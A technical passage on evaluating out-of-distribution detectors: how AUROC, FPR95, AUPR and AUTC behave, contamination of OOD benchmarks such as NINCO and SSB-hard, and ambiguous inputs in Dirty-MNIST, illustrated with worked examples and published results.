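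These near-OOD results seem to contradict those of Bitterwolf and colleagues. DisCoPatch even does better on SSB-hard, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet, than on the far-OOD photographs of OpenImage-O. That would be surprising if its score mainly reflected a photograph's subject. But the discriminator has no class labels, and each patch covers only a sixteenth of the image. It may be sensitive to differences in sharpness, compression or resizing between collections, as the CIFAR discriminator probably was. Here, these differences would help it reject the near-OOD images instead of leading it to accept them.

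Content also seems to matter, because the near-OOD datasets lay closer to ImageNet than the far-OOD ones did in a two-dimensional map of the discriminator's features. To test whether the discriminator responds to source or content, one could collect new photographs of ImageNet's classes from the same sources as the OOD images. If the discriminator rejected those too, it would be detecting the source of an image rather than an unfamiliar class.

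Rejecting corrupted images can also discard correct classifications. Caetano and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a horse as OOD, which is reasonable for a system that checks whether a camera is working properly. At the threshold that accepts 95% of clean photographs, DisCoPatch rejects 89.4% of corrupted ones. If a classifier could label half of the corrupted images correctly, the system would discard at least 394 correct labels for every 1,000 corrupted images.

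The full-spectrum setting in OpenOOD v1.5 applies the opposite rule, requiring a detector to accept shifted images of known classes while rejecting new classes. Zhang and colleagues found this difficult for all current methods. DisCoPatch is poorly suited to the task because, at the same threshold, it accepts 39.0% of NINCO's photographs of unknown classes but only 10.6% of corrupted photographs of known ones.

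## How AUROC measures the separation, and what it leaves out

Testing a detector produces two lists of scores, one for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs. AUROC reduces them to one number that depends only on how the two lists interleave when sorted together.

### From a moving threshold to a count of pairs

Suppose a detector gives four ID inputs the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three OOD inputs the scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. With a threshold above 0.9, the system abstains on all seven, and as the threshold falls, it accepts them one at a time. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted (vertical axis) against the share of OOD inputs accepted (horizontal axis).

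| Threshold | Newly accepted | Share of ID accepted | Share of OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | ID | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | ID | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | OOD | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | ID | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | OOD | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | ID | 4/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | OOD | 4/4 | 3/3 |

The curve rises by 1/4 at each ID input and moves right by 1/3 at each OOD input. AUROC is the area under the curve. Each move to the right adds a strip 1/3 wide, whose height is the share of ID inputs that score higher than that OOD input. The three heights are 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4, so the area is (0.5 + 0.75 + 1) / 3 = 0.75.

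Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. Two ID inputs outscore the OOD input at 0.7, three outscore the one at 0.4, and all four outscore the one at 0.2. The ID input wins 9 of the 12 pairs, or 0.75. In general,

AUROC = P(ID score > OOD score) + ½ P(ID score = OOD score)

Ties count as one half because an ID input and an OOD input with the same score cross the threshold together. The ROC curve then cuts diagonally across a rectangle instead of following its edges, so half of the rectangle's area lies under the curve.

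Reversing a score whose AUROC is well below 0.5 on one OOD set would improve it on that set, but can make it worse on others. Reversing the PixelCNN++ density for CIFAR-10 would raise its AUROC against SVHN from 0.16 to 0.84, but lower it against CelebA faces from 0.88 to 0.12.

### What AUROC cannot detect

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. A discriminator's output D, its logit and the ratio D / (1 − D) therefore all have the same AUROC, as do a density and its logarithm. Rounding can change the AUROC by creating ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, D is exactly 1 for every logit above about 17, so it is safer to rank inputs by the logit.

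Dividing the seven scores above by 100 and adding 0.5 squeezes them between 0.50 and 0.51. The AUROC is still 0.75, but the scores are now useless as probabilities. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the inputs that receive 0.9 are ID. AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

AUROC also doesn't show how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, demonstrated this by simulating the scores of nine imaginary detectors. One detector with a perfect AUROC left a wide gap between the two groups, and another left almost none. A perfect AUROC means only that at least one threshold makes no errors on the test set. If the gap is narrow, a threshold set slightly too high or too low could make many errors.

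### FPR95, AUPR, detection error and AUTC

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single point on the ROC curve, where the system accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example, the system must accept all four ID inputs to reach 95%, so the threshold has to fall to 0.3. The system then also accepts two of the three OOD inputs, for an FPR95 of 0.667. AUROC averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that reject most ID inputs and that few people would use.

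AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR-in treats ID inputs as the class of interest, so recall is the share of ID inputs that the system accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID. As the threshold falls past each of the four ID scores, precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, so AUPR-in is their average, 0.854. AUPR-out measures how well the lowest scores pick out OOD inputs, and is 0.756 here. Both depend on how many inputs of each kind the test contains.

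Detection error is the average of the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted. It equals the overall error rate when ID and OOD inputs are equally common. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers report its lowest value over all thresholds, which is 0.25 in the example, while others report it at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. At that threshold, it equals (0.05 + FPR95) / 2, so it gives no information beyond FPR95.

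To measure the gap between the groups, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the same two error rates against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves, so lower is better. Their scores are higher for OOD inputs, but the metric is the same once the direction is reversed. The area under the curve of rejected ID inputs is one minus the average ID score, and the area under the curve of accepted OOD inputs is the average OOD score. Therefore

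AUTC = ½ (1 − average ID score + average OOD score)

AUTC is the difference between two averages, rescaled so that 0 is ideal and 0.5 means no difference. The table shows how each metric changes after compressing the scores into a narrower range and after repeating every OOD input ten times.

| Metric | Original example | Scores squeezed | OOD inputs repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
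| FPR95 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| AUPR-in | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.599 |
| AUPR-out | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.963 |
| Lowest detection error | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| AUTC | 0.392 | 0.499 | 0.392 |

AUTC is the only metric in the table that changes when the scores are squeezed. This sensitivity is intended, but it is also a weakness, because a designer could improve a system's AUTC by stretching its scores toward 0 and 1 without changing which inputs it accepts at any given acceptance rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting AUTC together with results at a fixed threshold.

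They also compared two real detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. ODIN uses softmax confidence after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image, while SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between inputs.

| OOD dataset | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | FPR95, ODIN | FPR95, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.336 | 0.264 | 4.3% | 14.1% |
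| LSUN | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.404 | 0.183 | 50.9% | 5.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP does better than ODIN on AUTC but worse on the other two metrics. Despite its better AUTC, SNGP was no less sensitive to the threshold. A stricter threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 reduced the share of Tiny ImageNet images accepted from 14.1% to 3.2% for SNGP, but only from 4.3% to 0.5% for ODIN. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wider gap makes detection more robust. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, discusses AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR95.

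### Which class is positive?

FPR95 is a false positive rate, so its meaning depends on which class a paper calls positive. If ID is positive, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted. If OOD is positive, the threshold rejects 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected. In the seven-input example, the first definition gives 67% and the second gives 50%.

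The difference can be much larger. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. FPR95 is 43% if ID is the positive class and 90% if OOD is. AUROC is 0.81 in both cases, because swapping the classes and reversing the score doesn't change which ID-OOD pairs are ranked correctly. AUPR changes because the swap exchanges AUPR-in and AUPR-out.

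Papers differ on whether in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are the positive class. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) treats ID inputs as positive, while *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) treats OOD inputs as positive. The OpenOOD benchmark made ID positive in its first version, by Yang and colleagues, and OOD positive in version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper as a precedent for making OOD positive, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the same paper among those that make ID positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) calls OOD inputs positive but measures FPR95 at the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of ID inputs correctly.

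A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is also more practical, because it can be set with ID data alone and stays the same for every OOD set. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires examples of those inputs, and the result changes from one OOD set to the next.

### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

In Caetano and colleagues' results on NINCO, a set of photographs for testing ImageNet detectors, AUROC and FPR95 rank two detectors in opposite orders. Their patch-based discriminator, DisCoPatch, had an AUROC of 0.943. NNGuide, which combines a classifier's confidence with an image's similarity to training examples, had an AUROC of 0.937 with a RegNet network. But NNGuide's FPR95 was 28.9%, much better than DisCoPatch's 39.0%.

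The two ROC curves must cross. DisCoPatch has more area under its curve, so it does better at some thresholds, but it does worse at the one that determines FPR95. An artificial example makes the mechanism clearer:

- Detector A ranks 94% of ID inputs above every OOD input and the other 6% below every OOD input. Its AUROC is 0.94. To accept 95% of ID inputs it must accept every OOD input too, so its FPR95 is 100%.
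- Detector B ranks 80% of OOD inputs below every ID input and scatters the other 20% randomly among the ID inputs. Its AUROC is only 0.90, but its FPR95 is 19%.

FPR95 generally puts only loose bounds on AUROC. An FPR95 of 39.0% is compatible with any AUROC from 0.58 to 0.98, depending on the rest of the curve.

On NINCO, FPR95 is 39.0% for DisCoPatch and 28.9% for NNGuide, but the paper's definition of FPR95 doesn't name the positive class. If ID is positive, DisCoPatch would accept about 590 more of NINCO's 5,879 images than NNGuide when both accept 95% of ImageNet photographs. The paper adopts its metrics from OpenOOD, whose version 1.5 makes OOD positive. If the paper does the same, the percentages are the shares of ImageNet photographs that the detectors would reject in order to catch 95% of NINCO. Either way, NNGuide does better at the chosen threshold, so the AUROC lead of 0.006 is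 a poor reason to prefer DisCoPatch for a system that will operate near that threshold.

### A score for each pair of datasets

An AUROC describes a detector on one ID dataset and one OOD dataset, and it can be very different for another OOD dataset. OpenOOD therefore averages AUROC separately over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. In version 1.5, the near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD datasets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. For ImageNet, the near-OOD datasets are NINCO and SSB-hard (49,000 photographs from 980 other classes), and the far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures and OpenImage-O.

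Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation outliers whose classes did not appear in the test sets. In the first version of the benchmark, some training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, which made the task ordinary classification. Gutbrod and colleagues built a similar benchmark from tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. The table gives AUROC for some of the methods in these benchmarks. ASH removes many of a network's feature values and rescales the rest, and MDSEns measures distance from the training classes in several layers of a network.

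| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Medical, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.532 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.716 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.576 |
| MDSEns | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.497 | 0.675 | 0.961 |
| OpenGAN | 0.537 | 0.546 | – | – | – |

MDSEns was no better than chance on near-OOD photographs for ImageNet, yet it had the highest average of 24 methods on near-OOD medical images. Its medical average was high partly because it combines its layers using validation data that includes OOD examples, and in the medical suite those examples came from the same collections as the test images. It also seems to respond mainly to differences in how images were made. It separated tissue slides almost perfectly when the species, cell type and scanner had all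 changed, but did much worse when only the cell type had changed. Gutbrod and colleagues call its results potentially misleading.

OpenGAN, the discriminator trained on generated features, did little better than chance on CIFAR-10, although Azizmalayeri and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.971 for it with the same ID dataset. The two tests differed in the outliers they used to select the checkpoint and in those they used to measure performance, and the method appears very sensitive to such choices. Its far-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.155 across three training runs, compared with 0.004 for softmax confidence.

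Near-OOD inputs are sometimes easier to detect than far-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group. Researchers also define these groups differently. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to measure distances between datasets and sort the datasets into near, middle and far groups. Images of house numbers were in the middle group for the CIFAR datasets and the far group for Tiny ImageNet. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew.

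### Averages that hide weak spots

When several OOD sets share one ID test set, the AUROC on the combined data is a weighted average of the separate AUROCs, so a bad result on one set can go unnoticed. For example, DisCoPatch's AUROC of 0.972 on corrupted ImageNet photographs is an average that includes 0.998 for Gaussian noise and 0.818 for JPEG compression. FPR95 was 0.3% for the noise and 54.7% for the compression. Caetano and colleagues found that most corruptions were about as easy or easier to detect at higher intensities, but the AUROC for JPEG compression fell from 0.836 at the mildest level to 0.781 at the strongest. This may be partly because ImageNet's photographs are themselves JPEG files.

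In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) designed NINCO, whose images belong to 64 classes, to expose such differences. They recommend publishing the result for each class. The best detector in their tests measured distances between the features of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs, it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often confusing them with sea lions, as a person might. It also accepted 73% of chicken quesadillas, confusing them with burritos, and 84% of donuts, confusing them with bagels, although people can usually tell donuts from bagels.

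They also tested detectors on simple synthetic images, such as a plain black picture that a broken camera might produce. They propose that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of such images. With a ConvNext network trained only on ImageNet, the distance-based score accepted every black, white and gray image, while softmax confidence accepted none. Three of the feature-based methods that often did well on natural photographs each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A detector that does well on near-OOD photographs can therefore still fail on inputs that look trivially easy.

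### OOD test sets full of familiar objects

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") after inspecting 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet and finding that many showed something from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some test sets included whole classes that overlap with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield", which overlaps with "hay". In other images, an ImageNet object appeared by accident, such as the zebras often shown in the "striped" class of Textures.

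When images in the OOD test set show objects from the ID classes, a detector that recognizes those objects will accept the images, and the test will count that as an error. If a share c of the OOD set is really ordinary ID images, an otherwise perfect detector ranks only half the pairs involving them correctly, so its AUROC is 1 − c/2.

| OOD test set | Share showing an ImageNet class | AUROC of an otherwise perfect detector |
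|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

The errors also favor weaker classifiers. One image shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognized the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and was marked wrong. An older network missed the pole and got credit for rejecting the image because its confidence was low. Removing such images from the Species sample lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with the distance-based score, so it also changed the gap between the two methods.

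Some detectors exceed the limits in the table, so they must reject many images of familiar objects. DisCoPatch's AUROC on SSB-hard was 0.958. Even if it ranked every ImageNet photograph above every truly unfamiliar image, it must also have ranked ImageNet photographs above the SSB-hard images of familiar objects in about 90% of pairs. Those objects may be small or partly hidden, which would lower a content-based detector's score too. Still, this is further evidence that DisCoPatch responds strongly to where a photograph came from.

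Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO by inspecting every image themselves and discarding any that was unclear. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, a larger set made with the same aim, which has 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes. Even a clean set reflects its makers' choices because, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein point out, no one can draw a random sample of everything a system might encounter.

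### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so the AUROC measured on it is an estimate. Suppose there are so many ID images that their scores are effectively known. Each OOD image then contributes the share of ID images that outscore it, a number between 0 and 1. AUROC is the average of these n contributions, and its standard error is at most

√(AUROC × (1 − AUROC) / n)

For an AUROC of 0.943 on NINCO's 5,879 images, the upper limit on the standard error is about 0.003, and the actual error is probably smaller. The lead of 0.006 over NNGuide may therefore be real for these 64 classes. But images of the same class tend to get similar results, so the relevant sample size for predicting performance on new classes is closer to 64 than to 5,879. That raises the upper limit to 0.029, nearly five times the lead.

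The uncertainty figures in OpenOOD v1.5 are standard deviations across three training runs tested on the same images, so they reflect random variation in training but not in the choice of test images. For the full ImageNet dataset, OpenOOD v1.5 ran each method only once and reports no standard deviation.

### Right answers against wrong answers

Researchers also use AUROC to test whether a classifier is more confident when it is right. AUROC is then the probability that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) explains that only the labels change, with "correct" and "wrong" replacing ID and OOD. Studies of language models that can decline to answer often report this version, since a model can answer even an ordinary question wrongly.

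The two AUROCs can differ greatly for the same scores. In the seven-input example, suppose the classifier is right on the ID inputs that scored 0.8 and 0.3, and wrong on those that scored 0.9 and 0.6. The correct answer has the higher score in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC for correct against wrong answers is 0.25. The AUROC for ID against OOD is still 0.75. If a study also counted every answer to an OOD input as wrong, the AUROC for correct against wrong answers would be 0.50.

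The version based on correct answers is harder to compare between models, because each model makes its own mistakes. Suppose a language model gets 60 of 100 questions right. It has low confidence in 30 of its wrong answers, but is as confident in the other 10 as in its correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.875. A better model answers those 30 questions correctly, as confidently as the rest, but makes the same 10 mistakes. Its accuracy is 90%, but its AUROC is only 0.5, which is chance level.

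### Do OOD benchmarks test the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that scores based on a classifier measure the wrong thing. A network may never learn the features needed to identify a foreign input, as in their example of an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, feature distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

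One experiment estimated how much a better score could help by training a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD images using the features of both. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC for ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. A nonlinear classifier might have done better, so this isn't a strict limit. Choosing the features that best separated ImageNet-OOD also made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. If the useful features depend on the OOD set, a high benchmark AUROC may depend partly on which OOD sets the benchmark happens to include.

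Their criticism also applies to density scores. Suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their density under a perfect model of the ID data gives an AUROC of 0.855. If the model's mean is moved far to the left, it describes the data badly, but the AUROC rises to 0.921, the highest any score can achieve on these two distributions. Li and colleagues also fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features on ImageNet and found that OOD detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse. AUROC on one OOD set therefore can't show whether a model has captured the training distribution.

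Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen uncertainty methods and found that a method's success at OOD detection can be a poor guide to how well it finds avoidable errors. They used about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image to estimate how much worse a prediction was than the best possible one. They then compared how the methods ranked on the two tasks, using a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The agreement was 0.18 for near-OOD detection and 0.04 for far-OOD detection. Chance differences between training runs can't explain the low agreement, because the avoidable-error rankings from two sets of runs agreed at 0.93.

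Agreement varied more than these figures show. When Paplhám and colleagues measured errors with other loss functions, agreement on the same images ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. On a set of faces labeled by apparent age, it was 0.64 for near-OOD detection and 0.47 for far-OOD. But agreement was low often enough that an OOD benchmark cannot replace a test of whether a score finds a classifier's mistakes.

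There is still a good case for keeping OOD benchmarks as tests of a narrower ability. AUROC is highest when inputs are scored by the density ratio, which is what a detector of foreign inputs should estimate. The objection that a classifier was never trained to recognize foreign inputs also applies less to a separate discriminator, which was trained to do so, although on particular negatives. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of Paplhám and colleagues' fourteen methods was almost the same for near-OOD as for far-OOD detection, with an agreement of 0.92, so the benchmarks were at least measuring something consistent there.

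OOD benchmarks are also much easier to set up than tests of avoidable error, because they need only two collections of images rather than many human labels per image, which few datasets have. Researchers can therefore test many methods on many kinds of foreign input, and such tests have revealed serious failures, including detectors that accept plain black images.

Changes in the rankings are partly predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model to shortlist detectors using measurements of how a classifier arranges its training data, without any OOD images for that classifier. On a type of network the model hadn't seen, the performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere. Finding the best detector on the shortlist would still take a test on suitable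 data.

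## Ambiguous inputs that belong to the task

A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is in-distribution if people sometimes write such digits, yet no classifier can label it reliably. The usual benchmarks contain few inputs like this, so a high AUROC on them is little evidence of how a discriminator scores ambiguous inputs.

### Ambiguity, rarity and error

Weiss and colleagues define an input x as truly ambiguous if more than one class c has a probability P(c | x) above zero. Taken literally, this includes a 4 with a one-in-a-million chance of being a 9, so the degree of ambiguity matters too. In the test images they created, the probabilities of the two digits differ by at most 0.25, so the more likely digit has a probability of at most 0.625.

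An input's ambiguity depends on P(c | x), the probability of each label given the input, while its rarity depends on the density p(x), and either can change without the other. The unusual implant in the ultrasound example is rare but would not confuse an expert, whereas a 4 that looks like a 9 is ambiguous but may be quite common.

A mislabeled input has a clear answer, but its label is wrong. Training on wrong labels can make a network's predictions for clear inputs look like predictions for ambiguous ones. If 10% of the clear 7s in a training set are labeled 1, a network that fits the data well will give a clear 7 a 10% probability of being a 1.

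An unambiguous input can also lie near a classifier's decision boundary, where the two highest class probabilities are equal. Each trained network has its own boundary, and a badly placed one can run through images that people can easily read. Weiss and colleagues point out that adding these clear images to the training set would improve the classifier, while adding ambiguous ones might not.

To look for ambiguity in MNIST, researchers took the 300 of its 10,000 test images on which a classifier's prediction had the highest entropy. They picked out by eye the 18 that seemed most ambiguous, but only a few of those were clearly ambiguous. Some of the other images were not valid digits, and some were ordinary digits that the classifier handled badly. High entropy is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity, and MNIST has too few ambiguous images to test a detector on them.

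### Two opposite failures

A confidence score gives similarly low values to ambiguous digits and to images from outside the task. An ideal classifier has a confidence of 0.5 on a digit that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, while Hein and colleagues' digit classifier averaged 0.654 on clothing. A threshold high enough to reject a typical clothing image therefore also rejects the ambiguous digit. The system abstains on both, but the score alone can't determine whether it should raise an alert about a stray image or report that the digit is either a 4 or a 9.

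Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a single network may even be more certain about a foreign input than about an ambiguous one. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction has the same entropy for both inputs, but its members disagree more about the foreign one. That entropy is the sum of the members' disagreement and their average entropy, so their average entropy must be lower for the foreign input. At least one member is therefore more certain about the foreign input than about the ambiguous one, and someone who trained only that network would have no way of noticing.

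Density and discriminator scores can fail in the opposite way, by accepting ambiguous inputs as familiar that the classifier can't label reliably. Neither score uses the labels. Shuffling all the labels in a training set would leave the classifier with nothing to learn, but it wouldn't change the density of any image or the output of an ideal discriminator.

The guesses can cause many errors. When Weiss and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits, the networks labeled 97% of new ordinary digits correctly but only 53% of ambiguous ones. If one input in ten were ambiguous and the system accepted every input, the ambiguous inputs would cause more than 60% of its errors.

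### When ambiguous inputs are rare in training

A density score rejects ambiguous inputs if the training data contained very few of them. For example, suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. An input halfway between the class means is equally likely to belong to either class, however far apart the means are, but its density drops sharply as that distance grows.

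| Class means | Probability of each label at 0 | Density at 0 | Share of training data with a lower density |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.130 | 17.6% |
| −3 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.3% |

A threshold that accepts 95% of the training distribution accepts the input in the first case and rejects it in the second. The rejection may be useful, since the classifier could only have guessed, but a rare input with a clear label would get the same low score.

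A discriminator's score also depends on its negatives, which in a GAN are the generated images. The generator may produce many blends of two digits. Suppose blends make up 2% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, and the two sets are otherwise alike. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the ideal discriminator outputs 2 / (2 + 10) = 0.17 for a blend and 98 / (98 + 90) = 0.52 for any other image. If only 1% of the generated images were blends, it would output 0.67 for a blend, scoring ambiguous digits as more familiar than clear ones.

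Some distance-based scores reject ambiguous inputs even when they are common. Mukhoti and colleagues give the example of DUQ, a network that assigns each class a center in feature space. An input's score falls exponentially with its squared distance from the nearest center. An ambiguous digit lies between two centers, so it can be as far from the nearest one as a foreign image is.

### Dirty-MNIST

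Mukhoti and colleagues created Dirty-MNIST to measure how well scores separate ambiguous inputs from foreign ones. They encoded pairs of MNIST digits with a variational autoencoder, mixed the two codes in each pair, and decoded the mixture into a new image. They then sampled several labels for each image from probabilities estimated by an ensemble of classifiers. They discarded images on which the ensemble disagreed strongly, which were mostly junk, and selected from the rest to cover a wide range of entropies. These images form Ambiguous-MNIST, and Dirty-MNIST combines them with an equal number of ordinary digits.

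Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, call the dataset the primary community standard for evaluating both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. They use one AUROC for separating ordinary from ambiguous digits and another for separating all the digits from Fashion-MNIST.

Mukhoti and colleagues' method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains a single classifier and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. The density of an input's features indicates whether the input is familiar, and the entropy of the softmax output indicates whether a familiar input is ambiguous. The researchers trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and measured how well each score separated it from Fashion-MNIST.

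| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small, early design) | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 (deeper) | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy did about equally well with all three networks because its values for clothing overlapped heavily with those for ambiguous digits. Half the ID test images are ambiguous, so each AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for ordinary and ambiguous digits. If the ResNet separated ordinary digits from clothing at least as well as it separated ambiguous ones, its AUROC for ambiguous digits alone was between 0.66 and 0.83.

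Feature density separated the clothing from the digits almost perfectly with the ResNet. Ordinary and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities, so the score accepted both kinds but did not separate them. With LeNet, feature density was worse at detecting the clothing than the same network's softmax entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to feature collapse, in which a network maps images unlike the training data to the same features as training images, and so gives them the same density.

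To prevent feature collapse, they look for networks that roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the distance between their features f(x₁) and f(x₂) should satisfy

K_L × distance(x₁, x₂) ≤ distance(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × distance(x₁, x₂)

for some positive constants K_L and K_U. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from having large effects. A ResNet helps because its layers add their input to their result, giving x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor L below 1, two inputs at distance d end up at least (1 − L)d apart. Spectral normalization caps how much each layer's weights can stretch distances. The cap in the Dirty-MNIST experiment was 3, which is too loose for this guarantee, so the evidence for the method comes from its results.

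The results were less striking on other datasets. For a larger ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, feature density had an AUROC of 0.979 against SVHN and 0.913 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.944 and 0.894 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. Removing spectral normalization lowered the feature-density figures only to 0.961 and 0.909, so the ResNet design may matter more. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, feature density reached only 0.594 on ImageNet-O. The 0.999 on Dirty-MNIST therefore comes from an easy far-OOD test, which the ambiguous digits made harder for softmax entropy.

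The difference between the scores also matters when choosing which images to label. In another experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues first trained a classifier on 20 labeled digits, then repeatedly added the five that a score rated most uncertain from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. The classifier reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels when they used feature density, but never got much above 50% when they used softmax entropy, presumably because softmax entropy kept selecting ambiguous digits whose labels did little to improve the classifier.

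Spectral normalization isn't always necessary. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, used a plain three-layer network and estimated an input's density from its average similarity to the training images in feature space. They flagged any image with a lower density than every training image. In a test set of 10,000 Dirty-MNIST digits and 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, this rule flagged every Fashion-MNIST image and no digits. How density is estimated may therefore matter as much as the network, at least when the two datasets are this different.

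Sun and colleagues also examined which inputs are most uncertain under other methods. With an ensemble, the most uncertain 5% of inputs were almost all clothing. With Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of one network switched off, some of the clothing was among the most certain inputs. Sun and colleagues suggest that extreme inputs can saturate the network, so that it makes the same prediction whichever parts are off.

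### How ambiguous is Ambiguous-MNIST?

Weiss and colleagues object that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images in Ambiguous-MNIST have unambiguous labels. Some of those images may still be ambiguous, because the labels are random samples. If the ensemble gives an image an 80% probability of being a 4 and a 20% probability of being a 9, five sampled labels will all agree about a third of the time. But networks trained on the dataset labeled 72% of its ambiguous test images correctly, well above the 50% expected for even splits between two digits, so many of the images probably have a clear answer.

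The objection doesn't undermine the main finding about softmax entropy. Entropy should separate clear images from clothing more easily, so replacing them with truly ambiguous ones would probably lower its AUROC further. The objection matters more for claims about detecting ambiguity. Sun and colleagues' second score, for images near a boundary between classes, flagged 96% of Ambiguous-MNIST. That must include most of the images with unambiguous labels, so the score may have responded partly to the artificial look of the blends.

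Weiss and colleagues also call the dataset circular as a benchmark, because its makers selected images using the kind of uncertainty scores it is meant to test. A score similar to those used for selection could have an unfair advantage or disadvantage.

### Sixteen detectors and four kinds of input

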